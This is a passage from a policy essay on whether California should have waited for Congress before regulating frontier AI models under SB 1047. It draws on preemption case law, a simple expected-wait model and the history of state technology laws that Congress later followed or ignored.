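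The argument for waiting would have been stronger if SB 1047 had tried to control exports or decide which countries could obtain a model. Kwon came closest to raising such an issue when he wrote that the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules. A state law that discouraged open releases could affect how many foreign users adopted American models, which is a question of foreign policy. Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty to reduce such effects, but the bill's critics doubted that this was enough.

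Lofgren and Eshoo also claimed that SB 1047 would barely hinder malicious actors, because someone in another state could release a modified model and Californians could download it. They underestimated the bill's reach beyond California, though the bill would not have covered a developer who did no business in the state or whose modifications cost too little to be covered. A federal law would reach the rest of the United States but would have the same problem with a model released abroad. By the same reasoning, California should have waited for an international agreement, which neither of them proposed.

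### What Newsom's veto message conceded

Newsom vetoed the bill but did not accept the argument that California should defer to Congress. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who said the state had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He said that safety protocols must be adopted and that penalties must be clear and enforceable.

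His conditions concerned the law's content. He wanted any California approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he thought SB 1047 relied too heavily on a model's size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

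Wiener mocked Newsom's objections as a claim that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, because a threshold based on cost can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But the objection about basic functions is weak for general-purpose models. A model that summarises emails for one customer may help another plan a cyberattack, and developers have to test the model before they know who will use it. Newsom's worry about small models is better founded, but it supports adding a capability test to the bill, not leaving the largest models without any rules in the meantime.

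Newsom gave federal work some weight. He cited the guidance that the AI Safety Institute was developing on national security risks as an example of the evidence that should inform a law. Lofgren went further. She praised the veto and agreed with him about the need for empirical data, but added that she thought the issue belonged in Washington. Newsom had just signed more than a dozen other AI bills, so he was plainly not waiting for Congress on AI in general.

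Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill. The members of Congress who had asked for a veto got one, but Newsom had conceded that a lack of federal action was a reason for California to act.

### The members' turn

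After the veto, Brad Carson, president of the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Pelosi and other Californians in Congress who had urged it, asking them to pursue AI legislation themselves. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, Carson focused on whistleblower protections. This was a shrewd choice because Lofgren and Eshoo had told Rivas that they supported that part of SB 1047. Carson noted that strict non-disclosure agreements had kept AI company staff from warning federal officials about risks.

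Lofgren's committee considered nine technology bills on 11 September, shortly before the veto. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (Lofgren, 2024) lists them. Most were about AI research, education, small businesses or standards. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, the House counterpart of the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, came closest to the subject of SB 1047. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act fitted the approach Lofgren and Eshoo had recommended, since it dealt with synthetic genetic material rather than AI models. None of the nine became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

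Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the whistleblower bill that Carson wanted, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the House task force, introduced it in the House.

By November 2025, some of the members who had opposed SB 1047 were complaining about federal inaction. Pelosi, Khanna and Bera signed a letter against a moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans were considering (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The signatories praised SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, as a "common-sense framework" and wrote that the federal government had yet to enact "or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive AI safety law. Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not sign, and Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress.

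It is consistent to oppose SB 1047 and later support SB 53, because SB 53 required much less of developers. But if Congress had not seriously discussed a comprehensive safety law by November 2025, it can hardly have been close to passing one in August 2024, when Khanna and Bera joined others in asking for a veto.

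## Does silence from Congress give a state a right or a reason to act?

California had the power to pass SB 1047 whether Congress was deadlocked, busy or uninterested. Wiener's complaint about Congress was therefore a political argument, and its strength depended on why Congress had not acted and how long its inaction was likely to last.

### Why silence does not displace state law

The clearest ruling on federal silence came from a dispute over petrol prices. In 1973, after an oil embargo, Congress told the president to control petroleum prices and barred conflicting state rules. Puerto Rico suspended its own price rules. Congress later phased out the federal controls, and the president's power to impose them expired in September 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico capped wholesalers' profit margins and forbade them to pass a new tax on to retailers. Oil companies sued, arguing that Congress had replaced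 federal controls with a free market that local governments could not interfere with.

The lower courts agreed with the companies, but in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum Corp.* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled for Puerto Rico without dissent. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that preemption needs a constitutional text or a federal statute behind it, so the end of federal price controls did not by itself preempt local regulation. Some members of Congress had plainly wanted a free market in oil, but "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". The United States had supported Puerto Rico, arguing in its brief that "only an operative federal statute can preempt state law".

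By this standard, the hearings, the Senate AI roadmap and the pending bills that critics cited in 2024 had no effect on California's power to legislate. The state was in a stronger position than Puerto Rico because no federal statute had ever set safety duties for frontier model developers.

A federal agency's decision not to regulate usually leaves state law in force too. In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer under Illinois tort law, partly because the propeller had no guard. The Coast Guard had decided in 1990 not to require guards, after an advisory group studied them for 18 months. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the claim because it treated that decision as a federal judgement that requiring guards would be inappropriate.

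The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which FindLaw reproduces. The Coast Guard had found that the accident data did not meet its strict criteria for a federal rule, and it doubted that any one guard would suit all boats. But it had not decided that states should not require guards.

Lofgren's main objection to SB 1047, that the science of AI testing was too immature, resembles the Coast Guard's reasoning. It could explain why Congress had not legislated, but it would not be a federal policy against state rules. The comparison is limited because Sprietsma's husband was seeking damages under tort law. The federal boating statute expressly restricted state safety regulations, so an Illinois statute requiring guards would have been harder to defend. Federal law placed no such restriction on state AI laws in 2024.

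### The exception for a deliberate choice

Congress can decide that nobody should regulate something. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court recognised that a federal decision not to regulate "may imply an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated". Such a determination would displace state law as effectively as a federal rule.

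The exception did not apply in that case. Arkansas wanted to regulate the wholesale rates of a rural electricity cooperative. The Federal Power Commission had declined to do so in 1967, but only because it thought it lacked jurisdiction, and it had asked Congress for more power. Congress had passed the underlying statute in 1935 to fill a gap in regulation, "not to perpetuate one", so Arkansas could regulate the rates.

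Five years later, the oil companies relied on the same exception against Puerto Rico. Scalia answered that if deliberate inaction were enough by itself, it could always preempt state law, "which cannot be". Courts could infer preemption only from "inaction joined with action", meaning a comprehensive federal scheme that intentionally left part of its field uncontrolled. He distinguished a 1986 case in which Congress had removed some natural gas purchases from the federal regulator's control but kept a comprehensive scheme for the industry. Mississippi therefore could not tell a pipeline company how to divide its purchases among gas owners.

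Nothing Congress had done about AI by 2024 came close to preempting a state law like SB 1047. The National AI Initiative Act did not regulate developers, and the Senate AI roadmap was not a law. Ball and Rozenshtein may have been right that Congress's inaction was "a deliberate choice", but Congress had not put that choice into a statute. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have been a weak basis for preemption even if it had passed, because the voluntary testing programme it proposed was not a comprehensive scheme of regulation.

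Congress could make an explicit choice by enacting a bill like the draft that two House members, one from each party, released in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Courts would then not have to infer Congress's intent from its silence.

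A president cannot supply the missing statute either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay on the order, argues that the executive branch cannot displace state law without authority from Congress. The department's first moves fit that view. In April 2026 it joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department alleged that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint did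 not mention the law's possible effects on other states.

### The limit that applies even when Congress is silent

The Constitution restricts some state laws even when Congress has not acted. Courts have read its grant to Congress of power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The limit mainly stops states from protecting their own businesses against out-of-state competitors. A court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but courts rarely do so.

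The most relevant test came from California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on producers in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the dismissal of the producers' challenge. The Court refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that control business practices elsewhere. It observed that Congress could displace Proposition 12 but had not done so by statute.

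SB 1047 would have had a good chance of surviving a similar challenge. It treated developers alike wherever they were based, and many of the companies it would have burdened were Californian. But a developer could have argued that the burden was excessive. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that online companies can now adapt their services to each state's rules, which weakens complaints about conflicting state laws. That point applies better to a chatbot's features, which a company can switch off in one state, than to SB 1047, whose duties began before a company had trained its model. A company would be unlikely to train a separate frontier model for California.

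### Failure to act and a decision not to act

Nearly all congressional silence has the same legal effect, but it should matter politically whether Congress failed to act or decided not to. Congress fails to act when a majority wants a law but procedure blocks it, as when a bill has 55 supporters in the Senate and needs 60. It decides not to act when most members have considered the matter and think the country is better off without a law.

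Wiener's argument is strong where most members of Congress think a problem needs a law but have failed to pass one. A state that steps in does not contradict their judgement, and without state action its residents would go unprotected because of Senate rules or a crowded calendar. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that states may step in when gridlock makes national action implausible, perhaps to force Congress to respond.

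If Congress has decided against a law, its inaction is a poor reason for a state to pass one, because it shows only that the majority disagrees. The state keeps its legal power to act and may still be right about the danger, but it has to defend the law on its merits. Some members of Congress, though, might oppose a federal law because they think states should handle the problem, and their opposition would be no reason for a state to hold back.

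Many cases fall between these two. Both chambers may want a law but disagree about its content, as they did over children's online safety. A state can then fairly say that Congress considers the existing law inadequate, but not that Congress supports the state's remedy. Congress may also have formed no view, because most members have never had to vote on the question.

Silence alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The same problem arises in disputes over presidential power, where *The Sounds of Silence* (Morrison 2013) describes Supreme Court justices using congressional inaction both to support a president's power and to deny it. People often assume an explanation without noticing. At a lawyers' discussion of AI, the chief judge of the federal trial court in northern California implied that Congress wanted to act by asking whether its "inability to pass laws" would leave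 the matter to the courts (Law360, *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*).

Recorded votes are the best evidence of whether Congress failed to act or decided not to. If a bill wins a majority in both chambers but falls short of 60 votes in the Senate, procedure has blocked it. If a majority votes it down after debating its merits, Congress has made a decision. If more than half the members of each chamber cosponsored a bill that did not pass, that would also suggest a failure to act, though members sometimes sponsor bills they do not expect to pass.

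Committee approval is weaker evidence, since it shows only what the committee's members wanted. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September. The House's leaders might have been short of time, or held the bills back because too few members supported them. We would need a count of likely votes to know which.

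By these tests, Congress had neither clearly failed nor clearly decided on frontier models by August 2024. Neither chamber had held a floor vote on safety duties for the developers of these models. A Senate committee had approved the binding Thune–Klobuchar bill, which suggests some support for regulation, but that bill dealt with particular high-risk uses. The Senate AI roadmap left open when testing should become compulsory. Most members had probably not made up their minds.

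Wiener's explanation, that the technology industry had "incapacitated" Congress, could fit either account. If companies persuaded most members that regulation would do harm, Congress made a decision, even if Wiener thought it a bad one. But Congress failed if companies persuaded a few leaders to keep a popular bill off the floor. Wiener offered little evidence about which had happened with AI.

### Should one state decide for the country?

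Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that a California law would set the level of risk for all Americans closely resembles Justice Brett Kavanaugh's objection in the pork case. Howe (2023) recounts in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law* that Kavanaugh, who dissented in part, accused California of trying to impose its "moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country. He also feared that other states would copy the method on issues such as immigration and abortion. A Californian who likes SB 1047 might not welcome a Texas law that used the same leverage over AI companies for a different purpose.

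The objection is stronger for AI models than for most products. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a theory that the most local government able to manage a problem should do so, as long as it bears the full effects of its policy. California would not have borne the full effects of SB 1047, because people everywhere use the same models. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore find the case for federal regulation strongest in model development. But they think one state's unusual law justifies federal intervention only if the law is also flawed in substance and likely to become the national standard in practice.

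Wiener's supporters replied that Congress could override California whenever it liked. Congress had overridden Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food. But DTN's *An Urban's Rural View* (2023) pointed out that it had not overridden California's pork law by the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, although many producers had asked it to. An override needs votes too, so the reply is least reassuring when Congress is deadlocked, which is also when a state has the best reason to act.

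Still, Congress may find it easier to override a state law than to pass a safety law. A costly state law gives companies that may have preferred no legislation a reason to lobby for a federal law. If Wiener was right about the industry's power in Washington, Congress would have been more likely to override SB 1047 than to pass something like it. An override was therefore a more realistic check on California than his talk of paralysis suggests, but any federal law that overrode SB 1047 might have been weak.

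### How long is the wait?

The expected wait for a federal law depends heavily on how likely Congress is to act. Suppose Congress has the same chance, *p*, of passing a good law on frontier models each year. The expected wait in years, *W*, always includes the first year. With probability 1 − *p*, Congress does not act in that year and the wait starts again. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which simplifies to *W* = 1/*p*. To take some illustrative values, a yearly chance of 10 percent means an expected wait of 10 years, 20 percent means 5 years, and 30 percent means about 3.3 years.

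Congress could take much longer than average to act. If dangerous models were three years away and Congress had a 10 percent chance of acting each year, the probability that it would not have acted by then would be 0.9³, or 73 percent. At a yearly chance of 20 percent, the probability would be 51 percent. Even for a fairly active Congress, with a yearly chance of 30 percent, it would be 34 percent.

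Now suppose that having no law causes the country 3 more points of expected harm a year than a good federal law would. A state law reduces this to 2 points, including its running costs, but setting it up adds 4 points once. The total expected harm while waiting for a federal law is then 3/*p* without a state law and 4 + 2/*q* with one, where *q* is the yearly chance of a federal law once the state has acted. The table shows how many points the state law saves, with negative numbers where it does more harm than good.

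| Yearly chance without a state law | Expected wait | Saving if the state law halves the chance | Saving if the chance stays the same | Saving if the state law raises the chance by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | −14 | +6 | +12.7 |
| 20% | 5 years | −9 | +1 | +4.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | −7.3 | −0.7 | +1.6 |

If the state law has no effect on Congress, it is worth passing when the expected wait for Congress to act exceeds four years, which is the same as a yearly chance of action below 25 percent. The inaction argument in its simplest form is that a state law is worth more when Congress is less likely to act.

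But the result depends heavily on how the state law affects Congress. If Congress has a 20 percent chance of acting each year, the state law saves only 1 point, and that gain would disappear if the chance fell to about 18 percent. A state law could lower the chance by making the problem seem solved, or raise it by giving companies a reason to want one national rule. Older technology laws offer some evidence on which effect is more common.

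The example assumes that the federal law would be better than the state's. If Congress instead passed a weak ceiling, the country could end up with less protection than the state law had given it, so a state law that hastened the ceiling might do harm. The example also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but an election or a serious accident could change it suddenly.

In the table, the case for a state law is strongest when Congress is least likely to act. But Congress may be unlikely to act because most of its members see little danger, and those members would reject the figure of 3 points a year. Someone who thought that having no law did no harm would see only drawbacks in the state law, however long Congress took to act.

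## Do state technology laws bring federal laws about or hold them back?

State technology laws have both brought federal laws about and held them back. They have often led Congress to take up a subject, but less often to pass a law. Some of the federal laws that followed were much weaker than the state laws that prompted them.

### How a state law can hurry Congress

Most companies would rather have no new rules, but once several states have passed different ones, a single federal law may cost them less. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian described this effect in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). According to DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), the 1985 paper attributed the first major federal air pollution laws partly to carmakers and soft-coal producers, who feared inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws.

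A company may start to support a federal law once enough states have passed their own. Suppose, for example, that each state's law costs a company $2 million a year and a federal law replacing them would cost it $9 million. Three state laws would cost the company $6 million, so it would have no reason to want the federal law until there were five, which would cost $10 million. But if it could follow the strictest state's rule everywhere for $7 million, the number of state laws would stop mattering. It would then support only a federal law that cost less than $7 million, which would usually be weaker than the strictest state's. Companies have the best reason to accept a demanding federal law when state rules contradict each other, or when making several versions of a product is very expensive.

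People who want more regulation may go to Congress too. A state may fear losing factories to states with laxer rules, or pollution drifting in from a neighbour, and it can solve neither problem alone. DeShazo and Freeman call the moment when both camps want a federal law the "regulatory sweet spot". Fu and Phillips-Robins found a similar pattern in their history of past technologies. They think Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before any is deeply entrenched. Major preemption laws have also usually had support from both parties.

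A single state can force Congress to take up a subject. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, argued that Congress tends to avoid divisive issues, leaving them to federal agencies while its members attend to services for their constituents. When a state regulates a business, the business asks Congress to override the state, and Congress then has to debate the issue in public. Hills thought that business groups had a steadier incentive to seek preemption than their opponents had to resist it. He therefore wanted courts to leave state laws standing unless Congress had clearly displaced them, so that business groups, the side more likely to go to Congress, would have to do so. His theory does not predict that Congress will pass a law, or that any law it passes will be good.

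A state can test a rule that Congress later copies. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a state may legislate even when it expects federal action, to prove that an approach works or to improve its position in bargaining for an exemption.

### How a state law can get in the way

A federal bill that limits how strict state laws can be could weaken the law in a state that already has a strong one. That state's members of Congress then have a reason to oppose the bill, even when it would help everyone else. Their opposition matters more if they come from a large state like California, which has 52 of the 435 seats in the House, than from Vermont, which has one.

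State laws can also reduce the demand for a federal law. Residents of states with such laws already have protection, and companies sometimes extend it to customers elsewhere. For example, Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give all its American customers the main rights in California's privacy law. Campaigners may also decide that they can win more in friendly state legislatures than in Washington.

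Once states have passed their own laws, Congress must agree on what happens to those laws as well as on what the federal rule should be. The members who most want a strong federal rule are often those who most want to keep the state laws, so a bill can fail over preemption.

These effects can all occur at once, because a bill has to reach the agenda and then pass. Suppose that without a state law Congress has a 20 percent chance of seriously taking up a subject in a given year and a 50 percent chance of passing a bill once it does, so the chance of a federal law is 10 percent. Now suppose a state law raises the chance that Congress takes up the subject to 60 percent, but a fight over preemption lowers the chance of passage. If the chance of passage falls to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 6 percent. If it falls only to 30 percent, the overall chance rises to 18 percent. Hills could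 therefore be right about the agenda even where state laws make a federal law less likely.

### Car exhaust, 1965 and 1967

California's limits on car exhaust, in place by the early 1960s, are the best example of a state law that led to a strong federal one. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that Los Angeles smog made California a special case that nobody else needed to copy. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules and "the industry panicked", according to an interviewee in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018).

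Congress authorised federal exhaust standards in October 1965, starting with 1968 models, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. California was then the only state with exhaust standards, but the fear of a patchwork of state rules still mattered. National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* traces the decision mainly to testimony from a federal health official, who said that, as a carmaker, you would "go out of your mind" trying to satisfy different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania.

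Two years later the manufacturers asked Congress to override state standards. The main dispute was over California. Stanford recounts that a House committee removed the state's exemption from the bill, but the full House restored it by a wide margin after Californians of both parties fought for it. The final law allowed a waiver only for states that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. Supporters of the compromise expected the state to serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country.

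The first federal standards were close to those California already had, so they gave most Americans more protection without reducing Californians'. In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. In 1990 it barred those states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", one that met neither the federal nor the Californian standard. By 2024 California had received more than 100 waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024).

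However, the arrangement is not secure. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

Carmakers' fear of state rules explains only part of federal air pollution law. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that the Clean Air Act of 1970 passed because older industrial states were already cleaning up their air, and a federal minimum forced less developed states to bear similar costs, so they could not lure factories away with laxer rules. On this account, Congress acts when a large enough group of states expects to gain from binding the others, whether or not companies want uniform rules. But Johnston is mostly explaining rules for factories and power plants, and the 1965 and 1967 hearings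 are good evidence that uniformity mattered for cars.

### Spam and genetically modified food

Congress moved much faster on junk email, but its law overrode California's. In September 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 a message. The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act 97–0 in October, the House passed its version 392–5 in November, and President Bush signed the final bill on 16 December. It took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's ban was due to start.

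CAN-SPAM lets a company email strangers until they ask it to stop, and does not let recipients sue. It overrode most state rules on commercial email, except those against fraud and deception. It was weaker than the law Californians were about to get, but an improvement for people in states with no spam law.

The dates suggest that California's law hurried Congress, but it cannot have started the process. Senators Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden had been proposing federal spam laws since 2000, and in April 2003 they introduced the bill that became law. By then more than 30 states had some kind of spam law. California's law probably made the final bill more urgent for marketers, who had three months before the lawsuits could begin.

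Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food, which took effect on 1 July 2016, had a clearer effect on Congress. In 2015 the House voted 275–150 for a bill that would have barred state labelling laws and made labels voluntary nationwide. A similar bill won 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate in March 2016. Senators then agreed on a compulsory national standard, which passed 63–30 on 7 July and became law later that month.

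The new law let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and it set no fines. Disclosure did not become compulsory until 2022. Vermonters therefore lost a plain label, while most other Americans gained a weak form of disclosure. The failed vote in March also shows why companies sometimes accept a federal rule they dislike, since they couldn't get preemption without one.

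Companies feared other states' labelling laws as well as Vermont's. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had proposals pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins also stress that experts broadly agreed the food posed no additional risk, which made Vermont's law easier to attack. A state law with better evidence behind it might have fared better in Congress.

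### Where Congress did not follow

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen certain personal data about them. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold records to criminals posing as businesses. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to, and then told about 110,000 people elsewhere after a public outcry. Other states quickly began passing similar laws, and Alabama was the last to do so, in 2018.

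Congress considered general breach-notice bills for years. The House passed one by voice vote in 2009, but the Senate did not take it up. By 2015 states had their own laws to protect, and 47 attorneys general asked Congress not to displace them. Federal breach-notice rules still cover only certain fields, such as health care.

Fifty state breach-notification laws did not force Congress to pass a general one, which counts against the simple claim that a patchwork of state laws leads to a federal law. Companies did ask for a single standard, but a company that suffers a breach can usually manage by following the strictest applicable deadline and sending a slightly different letter in each state. That costs far less than designing several car engines. Because every state had acted, most voters already had much of the protection they wanted and little reason to demand a federal law.

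The theory that state laws lead to federal ones failed more clearly on climate change. In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman thought state laws had brought both industry and environmentalists to Congress, and that a federal statute would probably soon include cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in June 2009, 219–212. The Senate never voted on it, and its leaders gave up in July 2010.

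DeShazo and Freeman were largely right about who would ask for a federal law, but those requests were not enough to pass one. Johnston's explanation is that most states would have lost more than they gained in the short and medium term because they relied heavily on coal or gas, while the benefits were distant and spread across the world. State laws cannot easily change that calculation.

### The federal privacy bills

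California's legislature passed its privacy law to avoid a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. California legislators can't easily amend a law that voters have passed, so companies and legislators preferred a bill. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a bill by 28 June. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that day without a dissenting vote, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it within hours.

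The law let Californians see the data that large companies held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. In 2020 voters strengthened it and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce it.

Business groups reacted as Hills would have predicted. By September 2018 the US Chamber of Commerce was calling for a federal privacy law that would override state ones. A year later 51 chief executives asked congressional leaders for the same thing. But Democrats and Republicans wanted different laws. In late 2019 Senator Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a bill that would have left stronger state laws in place and let people sue. The committee's Republican chair, Roger Wicker, drafted one that would have done neither.

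The two sides came closest to agreement in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Republicans accepted a limited right for people to sue companies, and Democrats accepted preemption of most state privacy laws. The bill was stronger than California's law in several respects. For example, it would have required companies to collect only the data they needed for their products or services, and it would have banned discriminatory uses of data.

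The federal privacy bill also divided California's own members of Congress. Eggerton's *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 to 2 on 20 July. The two votes against were from Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, who objected to its preemption of state law. Eshoo had wanted the bill to set a federal floor.

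On 1 September Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law and that states must be able to respond to changes in technology. Newsom and the state's privacy agency had made similar objections. The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor, and this one never did. Another obstacle was that Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak and did not support it.

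Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. It too would have displaced most state privacy laws while letting people sue. California's privacy agency again objected, but this time the main opposition came from House Republican leaders, who disliked the right to sue, and from civil rights groups, which withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, minutes before the session was due to start. Less than seven weeks later, Wiener wrote to Lofgren about Congress's failure on privacy.

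After the 2024 election, House Republicans in the committee majority's privacy working group wrote the SECURE Data Act of April 2026 without Democrats. According to the law firm Hunton, the bill mostly follows the framework that most states with general privacy laws have adopted. States had therefore tested a model that Congress might copy, but it was not California's. Null (2026) criticised the drafters for choosing the weak laws some states had passed in recent years, and called the bill a major step back from earlier federal proposals.

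IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected the bill to override state registries of data brokers as well as general privacy laws. Roll Call reported that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the June hearing that the bill would stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step and would invalidate state laws on breach notices. Opponents quoted by StateScoop called the proposed standard "weaker than the weakest state law". The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) wrote that the bill would take away rights that more than 100 million Americans had under state law.

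Supporters of the SECURE Data Act cited the patchwork of state laws as a reason to pass it. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) blamed that patchwork on more than a decade of inaction by Congress. Opponents could point to the same state laws as something the act would destroy.

By late September, experts considered a federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026 (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). Some narrower rules had a better chance. In June, key House members agreed to include privacy and data-broker provisions in the KIDS Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026), but the bill had not become law by early December.

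The history of privacy legislation fits Fu and Phillips-Robins's timing theory fairly well. In 2018, companies feared a patchwork of state laws that hardly existed yet, and the parties in Congress were not ready to compromise. By 2022 they were, but California had a privacy agency and a voter-approved privacy law. By 2026, 22 states had privacy laws to defend.

### Stronger or weaker?

A federal law can count as stronger or weaker depending on what it is compared with, so the table compares each federal law with the leading state's law and with what people in states without such a law had before it passed.

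| Subject | Leading state law | General federal law | Compared with the leading state | Compared with states that had no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | California, early 1960s | 1965 and 1967 | Similar at first, and California could go further | Stronger |
| Commercial email | California, 2003 | 2003 | Weaker | Stronger |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont, 2014 | 2016 | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
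| Breach notice | California, 2002 | None | – | – |
| Limits on greenhouse gases | California, 2006 | None; a bill passed the House in 2009 | – | – |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | None; bills failed in 2022 and 2024 | 2022 bill stronger in several respects; 2026 bill weaker | Both bills stronger |

The 1990 federal law requiring nutrition labels was another relatively good result. State officials had feared a weak national rule, but legislators won the first Bush administration's support for preemption by writing a tough one.

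Three of the six subjects in the table produced a general federal law, but that does not mean that state laws succeed half the time, because scholars and journalists remember these cases for being important or dramatic. The Center for Effective Government's *States Losing Ability to Protect Public Due to Federal Preemptions* cites a June 2006 report for Representative Henry Waxman that counted 27 federal laws that had overridden state laws in five years. Most of those federal laws are obscure, and even that list contains only cases where Congress acted. To estimate a rate, one would also need all the state laws that Congress ignored, and some idea of what Congress would have done if states had not acted.

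In these cases, Congress acted when companies faced an imminent deadline or high costs from differing state rules, and when the two parties could agree on a replacement. The leading state kept its stricter rules only for cars, where it had a large, united congressional delegation and an established programme. California had an even larger delegation in 2003, but its spam law had not yet taken effect, so few people had a stake in defending it.

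### Did California help cause the inaction that Wiener cited?

California was partly responsible for Congress's failure to pass a privacy law, but probably not for most of it. The evidence against the state is from 2022, when a privacy bill with overwhelming support from both parties in committee did not get a House vote. The Speaker cited California's law as the reason. When Wiener told Lofgren two years later that Congress had not passed privacy legislation while California had, he did not mention that California's law was part of the reason.

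However, Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law long before California had one to protect. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress to legislate on online privacy in 2000, and President Obama proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights in 2012. The House would probably have passed the 2022 bill if Pelosi had allowed a vote, but the bill would then have had to get past Cantwell in the Senate, and it would still have been unlikely to become law that year. The 2024 bill collapsed mainly because of House Republicans.

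California's privacy law may even have made those bills possible, including the one Pelosi blocked. Within months of the law, companies that had resisted federal privacy rules began asking for them, and Republicans had little reason to accept lawsuits against companies except in exchange for preempting state laws.

Who blocked the privacy bills hardly matters for Wiener's forecast that Congress would not act. If powerful Californians will stop a federal law that weakens their state's protections, that is one more reason to expect no federal law. It matters more for his complaint that Congress had left a void, because some of California's leaders had preferred having no federal privacy law to having one that limited how far states could go. That may have been a reasonable choice for Californians, but it left people in states without a privacy law lacking the protections a federal one would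 have given them.

SB 1047 might not have had the same effect. Pelosi, Eshoo and Barragán, who had defended California's privacy law in 2022, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. If Newsom had signed it and Congress had then considered a weaker national law, the three would have been unlikely to lead the defence of the state's version. California's delegation would have been less likely to block a federal law, even a bad one.

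## Have state AI laws since the veto brought a federal law nearer?

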